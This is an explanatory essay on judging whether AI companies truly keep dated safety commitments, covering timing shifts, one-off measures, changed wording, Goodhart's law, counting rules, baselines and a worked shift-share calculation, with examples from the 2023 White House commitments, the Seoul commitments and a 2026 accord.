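# Timing shifts and lasting changes in reported compliance with AI safety commitments

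## Dated AI safety commitments and the ways a report can say they were met

Companies that build advanced AI models make public promises about safety, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or publishing a policy on severe risks. Some of these promises have a deadline, and when it arrives, the company itself usually reports the result. Readers want to know whether the company did what it promised and whether it will still be doing so a year later. The report rarely answers the second question, because "met" can describe very different conduct.

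A hypothetical company promises in January to "red-team every new model by 30 June". In red-teaming, people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do. By the end of June the company has six new models, and it later reports the commitment as met. At least six different histories could have led to that report.

### Six histories behind one report

The company may have changed how it works by hiring a standing team of testers and requiring their signed result before any release. In that case, the team tested all six models by June and the next one in September, when no journalist or official was asking. This is a lasting change, meaning a change in practice that continues after the deadline and the attention have passed.

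Suppose instead that the testers had finished three models and had booked the other three for July and August. With the deadline close, they tested those three in June. By the end of September they had tested six models, the same number they would have tested without the promise. This is a pull-forward, in which a company does later work early so that it counts before a deadline. It is one form of timing shift, a movement of activity from one period to another that leaves the total unchanged. The report is true, and testing three models some weeks sooner has some value, but the promise did not increase the amount of testing.

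A company can also move work later. In late June, with three of its six models tested, the company announces that it will finish by 30 September. It does, and in October it reports the commitment as met. This is a deferral, a timing shift in which due work, or the due date itself, moves later. The company may have an honest reason, such as a fault in the testing method or a development delay that left no finished models to test. An evaluator needs the original date, the new date and the company's reason, but an October report that mentions only the September date omits the original date and the reason.

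In another version, the company had not booked tests for the last three models at all. In June it hired an outside firm, which tested all three, and the contract ended. The promise did lead to tests that would otherwise never have happened. But hiring the firm was a one-off measure, meaning an action that improves the reported result once and that the company must repeat to get the same result again. The September model will go untested unless someone signs a new contract.

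The measurement window is the period or single date when someone judges compliance. Suppose an outside assessor reviewed every release from April to June. The company's staff routinely red-teamed each model in those months, then went back to testing about half in July, after the assessor had gone. This is compliance only in the measurement window. It differs from a pull-forward because the staff did none of the summer's work early, and from a single act because they kept the practice up for three months. The records from April to June look just like those of a company that changed for good.

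Finally, the company may have changed the promise in May from "every new model" to "every major new model", classed three of the six models as major, and tested those three. Such a change can be sensible, since a full red-team exercise on a small update to a tested model may waste the testers' time. But "met" then refers to the new wording, while most readers will have the old wording in mind.

Real cases are likely to be mixtures. A company might bring one test forward, pay a contractor for another and keep part of the new routine. Working out how much each contributed to the improvement requires a baseline, which is the level of practice to expect without a commitment or deadline. On 30 June, the pull-forward and the one-off measure both show six tests for six models. They differ only in whether the company had already scheduled the last three tests for the summer.

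### Event commitments and continuing commitments

The invented promise, "Red-team every new model by 30 June", is also ambiguous. It could mean that the company must clear a backlog by that day, or it could equally mean that the company must have a rule in force by that day and follow it from then on.

A promise to clear a backlog is close to an event commitment, which a company fulfils by a single act, such as publishing a document. A promise to follow a rule is a continuing commitment, which requires the company to keep up a practice, such as testing every new model before release. If the company promised to clear a backlog, the one-off contract in June fulfils the promise completely. If it promised to follow a rule, the contract is weak evidence of compliance, and a report on any date can only show whether the company has complied so far.

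A written counting rule would remove the doubt by fixing what evidence counts as fulfilment, for which models and by what date. If a company has not published one, an evaluator has to choose between the two readings and should state the choice before looking at the results.

### The commitments that companies have made

Four groups of promises supply most of the real material. They differ in who wrote them and in how much they leave open.

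In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included internal and external security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the trained parameters that form the core of an AI system. A White House fact sheet from that September, copied on the reference site Longterm Wiki, listed eight more companies and described the commitments as a stopgap until formal regulation. MIT Technology Review pointed out in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) that the commitments were unenforceable. The testing commitment is ongoing and has no completion date.

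The magazine asked the original seven companies for an account of their first year. Inflection declined to comment, and the other six described red-teaming. The magazine rated progress on testing as "Good". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the replies, thought it unclear whether the companies would have taken these measures without the commitments. A company can't resolve this baseline problem by listing what it has done.

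The next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had a deadline. The British and South Korean governments announced these commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 16 companies signed them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further organisations in an update of 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the number as 20. Any count of who met the deadline therefore depends on which list is used.

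*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, contains both kinds of commitment. The event commitment was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The continuing commitments include assessing risks before deployment and red-teaming for severe threats. In the extreme case, the signatories undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Changing an approach therefore breaks the Seoul commitments only if the signatory fails to give that explanation.

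The third group is safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Under the Seoul text, a framework should set out the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, the measures that will keep risks below them, and the steps the company will take if a model crosses one. Some companies add dated goals of their own, as Anthropic did in 2026. Companies write these documents themselves, and the Seoul text provides no outside body to enforce them. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the signatories of the 2023 commitments were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Her criticism applies even more strongly to a framework or goal that a company sets for itself, because the company can usually rewrite it.

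The most recent set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal quoted its clauses in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

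- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is not a law and names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies agreed dates for some of the controls in December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

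The accord is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL in October 2026. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, objected in the report that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the 2023 commitments included. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and Anthropic's said it was bringing in independent evaluators. The White House did not directly answer how it would monitor the companies. West's objection and the companies' statements can both be right, because a company can be doing real work under a promise so loosely worded that nobody outside could tell if the work stopped.

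### Why targets invite these responses

Social scientists studied this problem for decades before anyone set targets for AI safety. In the mid-1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about measures of the money supply, argued that a statistical regularity starts to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

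Christopher Hood and Barbara Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, set out how this happens. While nobody gains or loses by a number, the reported value and the true value are likely to be the same. Attach a reward, and people have a reason to report more of whatever earns it. From then on any change in the number has two parts:

reported change = change in practice + change in reporting

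An outsider sees only the sum. If the number is first reported when the target is set, as may happen with a new safety commitment, the outsider also has no earlier period unaffected by the target to compare it with.

Hood and Piotrowska attribute much of the reporting part to what they call creative categorization. Officials place an item in whichever category suits them, which they can do because the categories are written in ordinary language with vague boundaries. "New model" and "red-team" are vague too. A chatbot has arguably been red-teamed whether two testers spent an afternoon on it or a group of specialists spent six weeks.

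Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that heavy use of a social indicator in decisions will corrupt the indicator and distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, for example, officers could leave a complaint unrecorded until they had solved the case. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores rose, but the teaching prepared pupils less well for anything else. Similarly, a red team that rehearses only the attacks on an assessor's list would do better on the assessment but be less prepared for other attacks.

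Tony Blair's government began managing British public services by targets in 1998. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with senior officials to examine whether the gaming seen under Soviet planning had also appeared in Britain, and identified all three classic types. In the ratchet effect, managers hold back because a good result this year will raise next year's target. In threshold effects, managers concentrate on reaching the target and see no reason to exceed it. In output distortion, they hit the target at the expense of things that nobody measures. A dated promise that a company either meets or misses seems especially open to threshold effects, since a company that reports it as "met" gets as much credit for the bare minimum as for a thorough job.

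The English system that Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined in *What's measured is what matters* (2006) combined targets with what they called an element of terror. Voluntary AI commitments carry no comparable penalty, which should mean less gaming. But Bevan and Hood argued that such a system works only on the assumption that measurement problems and gaming do not matter, and that assumption looks even weaker when the company does the measuring. The public-sector record is a good reason to check a company's report, but it provides no estimate of how often AI companies game their commitments.

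### Gaming and timing shifts

To call something gaming is to make a claim about its purpose. Hood and Piotrowska describe gaming as tactical behaviour intended to gain some benefit by getting around rules or exploiting vague categories, or, in Bevan and Hood's phrase, "hitting the target and missing the point". It stops short of fabrication. Their stock example is a cartoon of a Soviet factory that has a production target in tons and makes one gigantic nail. The nail is real, and no rule forbids it. Hood and Piotrowska add that people will disagree about what counts as gaming, since some observers will see a reasonable workaround where others see gaming.

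A timing shift concerns when work happened. Test logs and release dates can establish that a company did in June what it had planned for August, whether its managers wanted a flattering report or its testers happened to be free then.

Hood and Piotrowska show how analysts can go wrong when they infer intent from a pattern alone. Researchers had treated a gap between the growth of a government's debt and its declared deficits as a sign of hidden spending. The British gap jumped around the financial crisis of 2008 because the government was openly rescuing banks by buying their shares, which added to debt but not to the deficit. Accusing it of gaming its accounts on the basis of that jump would have been wrong. An evaluator of AI commitments does better to establish first what changed and when, to print the company's explanation next to the finding, and to speak of gaming only where there is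 separate evidence of intent.

The pattern matters for safety even when the motive is innocent. A red-team result applies only to the model tested, and the next model may have new abilities. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press, in a report KSL carried, that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". At that pace, a company could truthfully report in July that it had tested every new model and by September be offering the public an untested one. Only the company with a standing team and a rule about release gives much assurance about the September model.

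The date of a test also matters less than whether it comes before release and after the model's training is finished. A company that tests late but delays release until the test is done has missed its deadline, but it hasn't exposed users to an untested model. If it instead moves the test up to June, tests an unfinished version and then trains the model further before release, it has met the deadline but knows fairly little about the model it is releasing.

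## Turning a commitment into a record that can be followed over time

An evaluator who starts work on the day a company reports success is late. By then the company may have replaced the original wording, and it is hard to choose a fair standard with the results already in view. The time to open a record is when the company makes the promise. The steps, in order, are:

1. Save the original text with its date.
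2. Split it into event commitments and continuing commitments.
3. Write the counting rule before looking at any results.
4. Fix the baseline.
5. Log the original due date and the current due date separately.
6. Set dates for later checks.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a good example because it had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines for "four central goals", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

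### Saving the text and splitting it

The September text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether its safety controls work. In December, according to CNA, the companies pledged to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The December wording adds a date but omits the word "independent", at least in the sentence CNA quotes. Someone checking compliance against only that version might accept any outside firm. It is safer to keep both texts and treat the December milestones as steps towards the September promise, unless the signatories announce that they have replaced it.

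Press reports differ on how firmly the companies committed to each milestone, so the White House statement itself is the text to save. CNA quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, but reports the other milestones as things the companies agreed or committed to do. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, attaches "will aim" to all of them and also lists year-end roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, which do not appear in CNA's account. The record below follows CNA, which quotes the statement at greater length, and leaves out the roadmaps until a second source confirms them.

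The evaluator should also record who made the promise and which models it covers. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI in September, but the December reports list SpaceX among the signatories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out a larger ambiguity in the 2023 White House commitments. The version seven companies signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company well behind its rivals could have released several models without the July version applying to any of them, while the September version would have applied to its next flagship.

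Splitting the text mostly means looking at the verbs. "Hire an external auditor" is an event commitment, which a company either has or has not met by the end of 31 December. "Monitor model safety" is a continuing commitment with no end date. The December sentence combines the two, so a company could truthfully announce that day that it had met the milestone even if its auditor had not yet examined any models. Faisal notes that the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit. The milestone on "minimum internal standards", due on 31 January, also has two parts, because a company can adopt standards in a day but must keep applying them.

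### Writing the counting rule and fixing the baseline

The accord offers little help with a counting rule. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the signatories did not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, what it should report, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The evaluator therefore has to supply a rule and publish it.

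A workable rule for the auditor milestone might be: "A company has met this milestone if, by the end of 31 December 2026, it has signed a contract with an outside firm to assess the safety controls on its models, and the company or the firm has published the firm's name, the date of the contract and its scope." Under this rule, talks with a possible auditor do not count. An existing contract counts only if it covers the controls named in the accord, so a contract to test only the company's office network would not count. Some companies may have a fair reason to keep a contract confidential, so the rule needs a "not shown" result as well as "met" and "not met".

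Above all, evaluators should write the rule for judging compliance before they read the companies' announcements. Suppose one company names its auditor but not the scope of the audit, and another describes the scope but withholds the name. An evaluator who has already read both announcements can write a rule that passes whichever company they trust more.

The record should have a separate entry for the auditor's independence that states who chose the auditor and who pays it, so readers can judge for themselves. The National Law Review observes that an auditor the company chooses and pays is in a different position from one a government agency appoints, though the company's auditor may still do a meaningful review.

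Establishing the baseline takes some research. OpenAI and Anthropic say they were already arranging outside assessments in October, two months before anyone set a deadline. A signed contract at either company on 31 December would therefore be weak evidence that the December deadline changed anything. The contract could still be an effect of the September accord, so the evaluator has to choose which promise to measure from. For the accord as a whole, the baseline is practice before 29 September.

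*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an older source, helps with that earlier period. It scored what companies' safety frameworks promised on many points. On external audit, Anthropic scored 75% for promising roughly annual outside reviews of whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. On having a board-level risk committee, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other four signatories of the accord 10% or less. A board committee meeting in January would therefore add little to what OpenAI had already put in writing, but at Meta or Nvidia it would be close to a new practice. These scores describe documents, some of which companies have since revised, so the evaluator should also ask each company what it was actually doing last summer.

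### Due dates, later checks and the resulting table

The record keeps the original due date unchanged and puts the current due date in a separate column, because overwriting a single date would hide delays. If a company announces on 20 December that it will sign a contract with its auditor by 31 March, the evaluator changes the current due date, notes who moved it and when, and quotes the company's reason. If the company then signs on 31 March, it is on time by the current date but three months late by the original one.

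Later checks apply mainly to the continuing parts of a commitment. Calendar dates alone are not enough, because a check in June may fall in a period when a company has released nothing. Adding a check at the first major model release after the deadline ensures that at least one check covers the practice in use.

The record would look like this on 4 December 2026, the day after the meeting. The milestones come from the White House statement as CNA reports it. The counting rules are proposals, since the signatories published none.

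| Milestone | Type | Counting rule | Original due date | Current due date | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | Event | The company names the team's head and describes its duties | 31 Dec 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | 30 June 2027: is the team still at work? |
| Hire an external auditor | Event | Signed contract; firm, date and scope public | 31 Dec 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | None |
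| Team and auditor monitor model safety | Continuing | Dated assessments by both for every major new model | None | None | First major release of 2027; 30 June and 31 Dec 2027 |
| Announce a process for internal controls | Event | A public document explains what the controls monitor and who runs them | 31 Dec 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | None |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | Event, then continuing | Dated standards in force; afterwards, evidence that staff apply them to each major new model | 31 Jan 2027 | 31 Jan 2027 | First major release after 31 Jan; 31 Dec 2027 |
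| Board committee meets to review compliance | Event, worded as an aim | The company confirms the date of the meeting and who sits on the committee | 31 Jan 2027 ("will aim to") | 31 Jan 2027 ("will aim to") | 31 Dec 2027: has it met again? |

The last row says only that the company "will aim to" meet the date, so if the committee first meets in March instead of by 31 January, the company has missed the date but has not clearly broken its commitment. To judge whether it tried, an outsider would need to know whether the board had appointed members and scheduled a meeting, and companies seldom publish such details. The fair entry in that case may well be "date missed, effort not shown". If Faisal is right that "will aim to" covers every milestone, the same problem applies to every row.

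### A single scoring of sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues had to do much of this work after the fact. The 2023 White House commitments came with no rule for scoring compliance, so the researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from their text and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers excluded press reports and leaks, and they stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group discussed the rest.

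The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined that September. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of them scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure is consistent with the company scores the paper describes.

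A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work but published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the companies had promised public disclosure under only one of the eight commitments. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically satisfied the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, which partly explains why it had the highest average, 92.2%. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 83.9%. A record with separate entries for "not shown" and "not applicable" avoids both problems.

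The study is careful, but it is a snapshot and cannot show whether a practice lasted. To find additional documents, the researchers asked a search tool what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signatures. For an indicator not tied to a particular model, such as offering rewards to people who report flaws, a company could earn the point with either a single contest in 2023 or a permanent programme. For model-specific indicators, the researchers scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024, and even good evidence about that model reveals little about how the company treated the next one.

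The information-sharing indicators show a gap between joining a forum and taking part in it. All 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven earned the point for a forum that shares information about risks.

A second scoring would help if it compared the same indicators one by one. Nvidia satisfied 15 of the 30. If it satisfied 15 again two years later, its total would still be 50%, even if it had dropped all of the original 15 and now satisfied the other 15. The scorers would also have to apply the same criteria as before, preferably to the old documents as well as the new. The two original scorers disagreed at first on 117 of the 480 scores, so a change of a few points between rounds might only reflect how a new scorer applies the criteria.

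After the 2024 US presidential election, for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the promises they had made to the outgoing administration. Only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, though they scored 80.0% and 73.3% in the study. Both companies may have carried on as before, but their scores can't show whether they did, because the evidence stops just before the new administration took office.

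Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did about each part and whether the commitment changed their conduct. This report would help a good deal with the baseline, but companies would need to publish a second and a third report on the same items to show that a practice had lasted.

### Commitments too vague to record

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A score of 0% means the framework does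 not mention a practice, and 100% means it sets the practice out to the highest standard. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks' provisions for each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and scored only what the documents promise, so a company with good practices but a document that promises little would score badly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

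Their finding about wording matters more here than the ranking. They conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or "determine whether commitments have been kept". Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company can't breach that sentence, because it allows both updating the measures and leaving them alone. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to judge the risks and decide how to respond. An evaluator can archive such sentences but can't write an honest rule for counting them as kept or broken.

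Other frameworks contain promises that could be added to the table as written. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to evaluate every three months or whenever a model's performance increased sixfold. Naver scored 90% on that criterion but 10% overall, so a framework's total score is a poor guide to whether a particular promise in it can be tracked.

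Clear wording also makes a failure easier to see. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limits. Stelling and colleagues could call this a lapse because xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

If a promise is too vague to judge, the evaluator should enter "cannot be judged as worded" and ask the company what evidence it would accept as proof that it broke the promise. If the company answers, the evaluator can add the answer as a counting rule with its own date. It would be unfair to invent a strict rule and then announce that the company broke it, since the company never agreed to anything so definite. The company also shouldn't get credit for keeping a promise that can't be judged.

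### Records and dates set by law

Some frameworks now have legal weight. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the risks of models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

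The Californian duty is the more useful of the two for an evaluator because it requires companies to publish a framework that anyone can save. Officials can hold a company to a framework it sends to the AI Office, but outsiders may have to rely on whatever the company also publishes. Saving each version matters in either case because companies rewrite their frameworks, sometimes without a change log or stated reason.

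The schedules in companies' frameworks are another source of repeated records. G42 promised annual external audits and internal reports on its models' capabilities at least every six months. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, dated May 2025, Anthropic promised outside compliance reviews about once a year. Each promise gives the evaluator a date by which a new document should exist. For a company under SB 53, a missed review might count as a violation, though Stelling and colleagues say the meaning of "violation" in the law is unclear. A company that wants to limit its legal exposure therefore has some reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

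Lawmakers can also move a deadline. The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In the record, the Act's first date stays in the original column, the new date goes in the current column, and "legislator" is entered as the party that moved it. A company that complies by the new date is on time. Lawmakers gave the same extension to the company and its competitors, so the delay is no evidence about how well that company keeps its promises. When a company moves its own deadline, it chooses to give itself more time, so the record should also include its stated reason and any earlier postponements.

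If there is evidence that a company lobbied for the legal delay, the evaluator can note that separately without marking the company late. The evaluator should also expect less work by the original date, because the duty is not yet in force, and a company that finished by then has done more than the law required.

The accord falls between these two cases because officials and companies set its dates together. If they meet again and agree to move the 31 December deadline, the note should read "task force and signatories jointly". The companies would then be on time by a date they had helped to choose.

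## Testing for work moved across a deadline

A company that does July's safety evaluations in June has fewer left to do in July. An evaluator can therefore look for a timing shift by comparing the surge at the deadline with any dip before or after it.

### Calculating the shift share

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Estimate the baseline for each period.
2. Add up the excess over the baseline in the period or periods at the deadline.
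3. Add up the shortfall below the baseline in the periods before and after, and subtract any surplus in those same periods.
4. Divide the shortfall by the excess.

The result is the shift share, the part of the excess at a deadline that a shortfall before or after it offsets:

shift share = net shortfall on either side ÷ excess at the deadline

In an invented example, a company with a deadline on 30 June normally completes 10 evaluations a month, and does so through May. It then completes 22 in June, 4 in July, 5 in August and 9 in September. The June excess is 22 − 10 = 12. The later shortfalls are 6, 5 and 1, which also total 12, so the shift share is 12 ÷ 12 = 100%. The company completed 40 evaluations from June to September, the same number as it would have completed at its normal rate.

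Suppose the company has the same June but then completes 9 evaluations in July, 9 in August and 10 in September. The shortfall is only 2, so the shift share is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. The four-month total is 50, so 10 of the 12 extra evaluations in June were new work. A contractor who left on 1 July may still have done them, in which case the increase was a one-off. A low shift share is therefore evidence against a timing shift, but it doesn't prove a lasting change. If the company had instead completed 14 evaluations every month after June, there would be no shortfall, and the retention ratio, which measures how much of an improvement remains, would be more useful.

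Step 3 subtracts surpluses because activity varies by chance. Suppose the company completes 7 evaluations in July, 13 in August and 10 in September, which together match the expected total. An evaluator who counted only July's shortfall of 3 would report a shift share of 25%, even though no work had moved. For the same reason, the ratio is useless when the excess is small. If the company had completed 11 evaluations in June, the excess of 1 would be ordinary variation, and dividing by it could produce almost any percentage.

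The shortfall can also come before the deadline. If an assessor counts only evaluations completed in June, testers who are nearly done in late May have a reason to sign off a few days later. If the normal rate is 10 evaluations a month, six in May and 14 in June are a shortfall of 4 followed by an excess of 4. When a company defers work past the deadline, the surge comes later, so the evaluator measures the excess in the month of the surge and looks for the shortfall around the original deadline.

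### How the window and the baseline change the answer

The evaluator must choose how many months to include (the comparison window) and what to expect in each. Either choice can change the verdict. The table applies different choices to the first invented series (22 in June, then 4, 5 and 9).

| Assumed baseline per month | Window ends in July | Window ends in August | Window ends in September |
|---|---|---|---|
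| 8 evaluations | 29% | 50% | 43% |
| 10 evaluations | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| 12 evaluations | 80% | 150% | 180% |

An evaluator who uses the correct baseline of 10 but stops counting at the end of July concludes that half of the June surge was new work, when none of it was. A window that is too long includes the effects of unrelated events. If the company returns to 10 evaluations in October and November but completes none in December because it is replacing its testing software, extending the window through December raises the shift share to 183%. The window should cover the period over which staff could plausibly have rescheduled the work, which is about three months for evaluations with a three-month booking calendar.

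A wrong baseline causes more error because it distorts both the numerator and the denominator. An evaluator who expects 8 evaluations a month overstates the June excess and understates the later shortfall, and so credits the company with a lot of new work. An evaluator who expects 12 makes the opposite mistakes and gets 180%. A figure so far above 100% usually means the baseline is too high or something else reduced activity after the deadline.

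A flat monthly baseline is risky for AI evaluations because the work follows model releases. A company that finishes three models in June and none in July will be busy in June and quiet in July with or without a deadline. A better baseline multiplies the number of models due for evaluation by the number of evaluations the company normally runs on each. But a company can reduce the number of models due by June by postponing a release to July, so the evaluator should keep the planned release dates as well as the actual ones. The evaluator should also choose the window and baseline before seeing the results, then report the shift share for neighbouring choices too. If it ranges from 43% to 180%, as it does in the last column, the evaluator should report that the data are inconclusive.

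### Purchases and pay moved across a date

Economists have better ways to build a baseline than drawing a line through past months. Under the Cash for Clunkers scheme, the US government paid car dealers $3,500 to $4,500 for each old, fuel-hungry vehicle that a customer traded in for a more efficient new one. Customers bought 677,842 cars under the scheme between 24 July and 24 August 2009. Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, estimated how many of those purchases would not have happened in that period without the scheme, and how soon sales dipped afterwards.

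They compared 957 US cities. Cities where many people owned qualifying old cars in 2008 had much more to gain from the subsidy, so the tenth of cities with the fewest such cars, relative to normal car sales, served as the baseline. On this comparison, the subsidy led to about 360,000 extra purchases in July and August, just over half of the headline number. Customers would have bought the rest in those two months anyway. An evaluator who treated the whole headline figure as the excess would have begun the second half of the calculation with a number almost twice as large as it should have been.

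The dip in purchases came quickly. In July and August combined, the cities with the most old cars bought 40% more cars than the cities with the fewest, measured against an average month in 2008. By March 2010 the cumulative gap had fallen to 5%, which implies a shift share of about 88%. The road safety agency that ran the scheme had predicted that the reversal would take three years, and the president's Council of Economic Advisers had predicted five. If either had been right, a check after seven months would have found little sign of a timing shift.

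National sales figures would also have been misleading. Sales were volatile before the scheme, and they jumped in March 2010 because Toyota offered cheap finance and other manufacturers copied it. Buyers in both groups of cities could take up those offers, so comparing the cities largely removes their effect. Mian and Sufi also repeated the calculation from starting months before the scheme existed, and none produced as large a surge or as sharp a fall. An evaluator with several years of test logs can likewise calculate the excess and the dip around months in which the company had no deadline.

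Even with this much data, the shift share is uncertain. In cities where exposure to the scheme was one standard deviation higher, people had bought extra cars equal to 0.21 of a normal month's sales by the end of August. By June 2010 the estimated gain was −0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.121 to 0.089. If the 0.21 is exact, that interval is compatible with a shift share from about 58% to 158%. Comparing cities would also miss any effect that raised sales equally in all of them. The published version, *The effects of fiscal stimulus* (2012), puts the extra purchases at 370,000 and reports that lower sales over the next ten months offset "most" of them, slightly weaker than the working paper's "almost all".

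A scheme with a high shift share can still succeed if it was meant to change when something happens. The Council of Economic Advisers described the purpose of Cash for Clunkers as moving spending from the future to the present, because the economy was weak in 2009. A safety commitment can likewise be meant to move work earlier. A company that moves its August tests to June meets the goal of a June deadline if the goal is to get tests done before a risky summer launch, but not if it is to get more testing done.

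People can move income as well as purchases. Top US income tax rates rose in 1993. In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, Austan Goolsbee examined the pay of several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995. Their taxable income fell substantially after the rise, but nearly all of the fall was a change in timing. Many had cashed in stock options in 1992, while the lower rate still applied. In the short run, a 1% cut in the share of each extra dollar that an executive could keep reduced taxable income by more than 1%. Treating that response as permanent would have badly overestimated the tax rise's lasting effect on taxable income.

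Comparing only the years before and after the rise would be especially misleading because it counts the moved money twice. An executive who normally receives $100,000 a year in taxable pay and moves $30,000 of it from 1993 to 1992 reports $130,000 and then $70,000. The drop is $60,000, twice the amount moved, though the two-year total is unchanged. Comparing a company's June evaluations with July's causes the same problem. In the first invented example, the count falls by 18, from 22 to 4, although the excess was only 12.

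The executives in Goolsbee's study could account for as much as 20% of the change in wage and salary income among the million richest taxpayers, and one person alone for more than 2%. Few companies build advanced AI, so one large testing programme could similarly make up most of an industry total. It therefore makes sense to calculate the shift share separately for each company.

Timing shifts also don't follow every change in incentives. In *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman reproduced the 1993 result with their own data but found no such shifting around the tax reforms of the 1980s. An evaluator who has found a company moving work across one deadline therefore still has to test for it at the next.

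### Moving the record, and what it costs

Sometimes organizations change when they record work without changing when they do it. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, local agencies in the United States trained people who had trouble finding work. The agencies could earn extra funding based partly on how many trainees had jobs on the day their files were formally closed. An agency could close a file up to 90 days after training ended.

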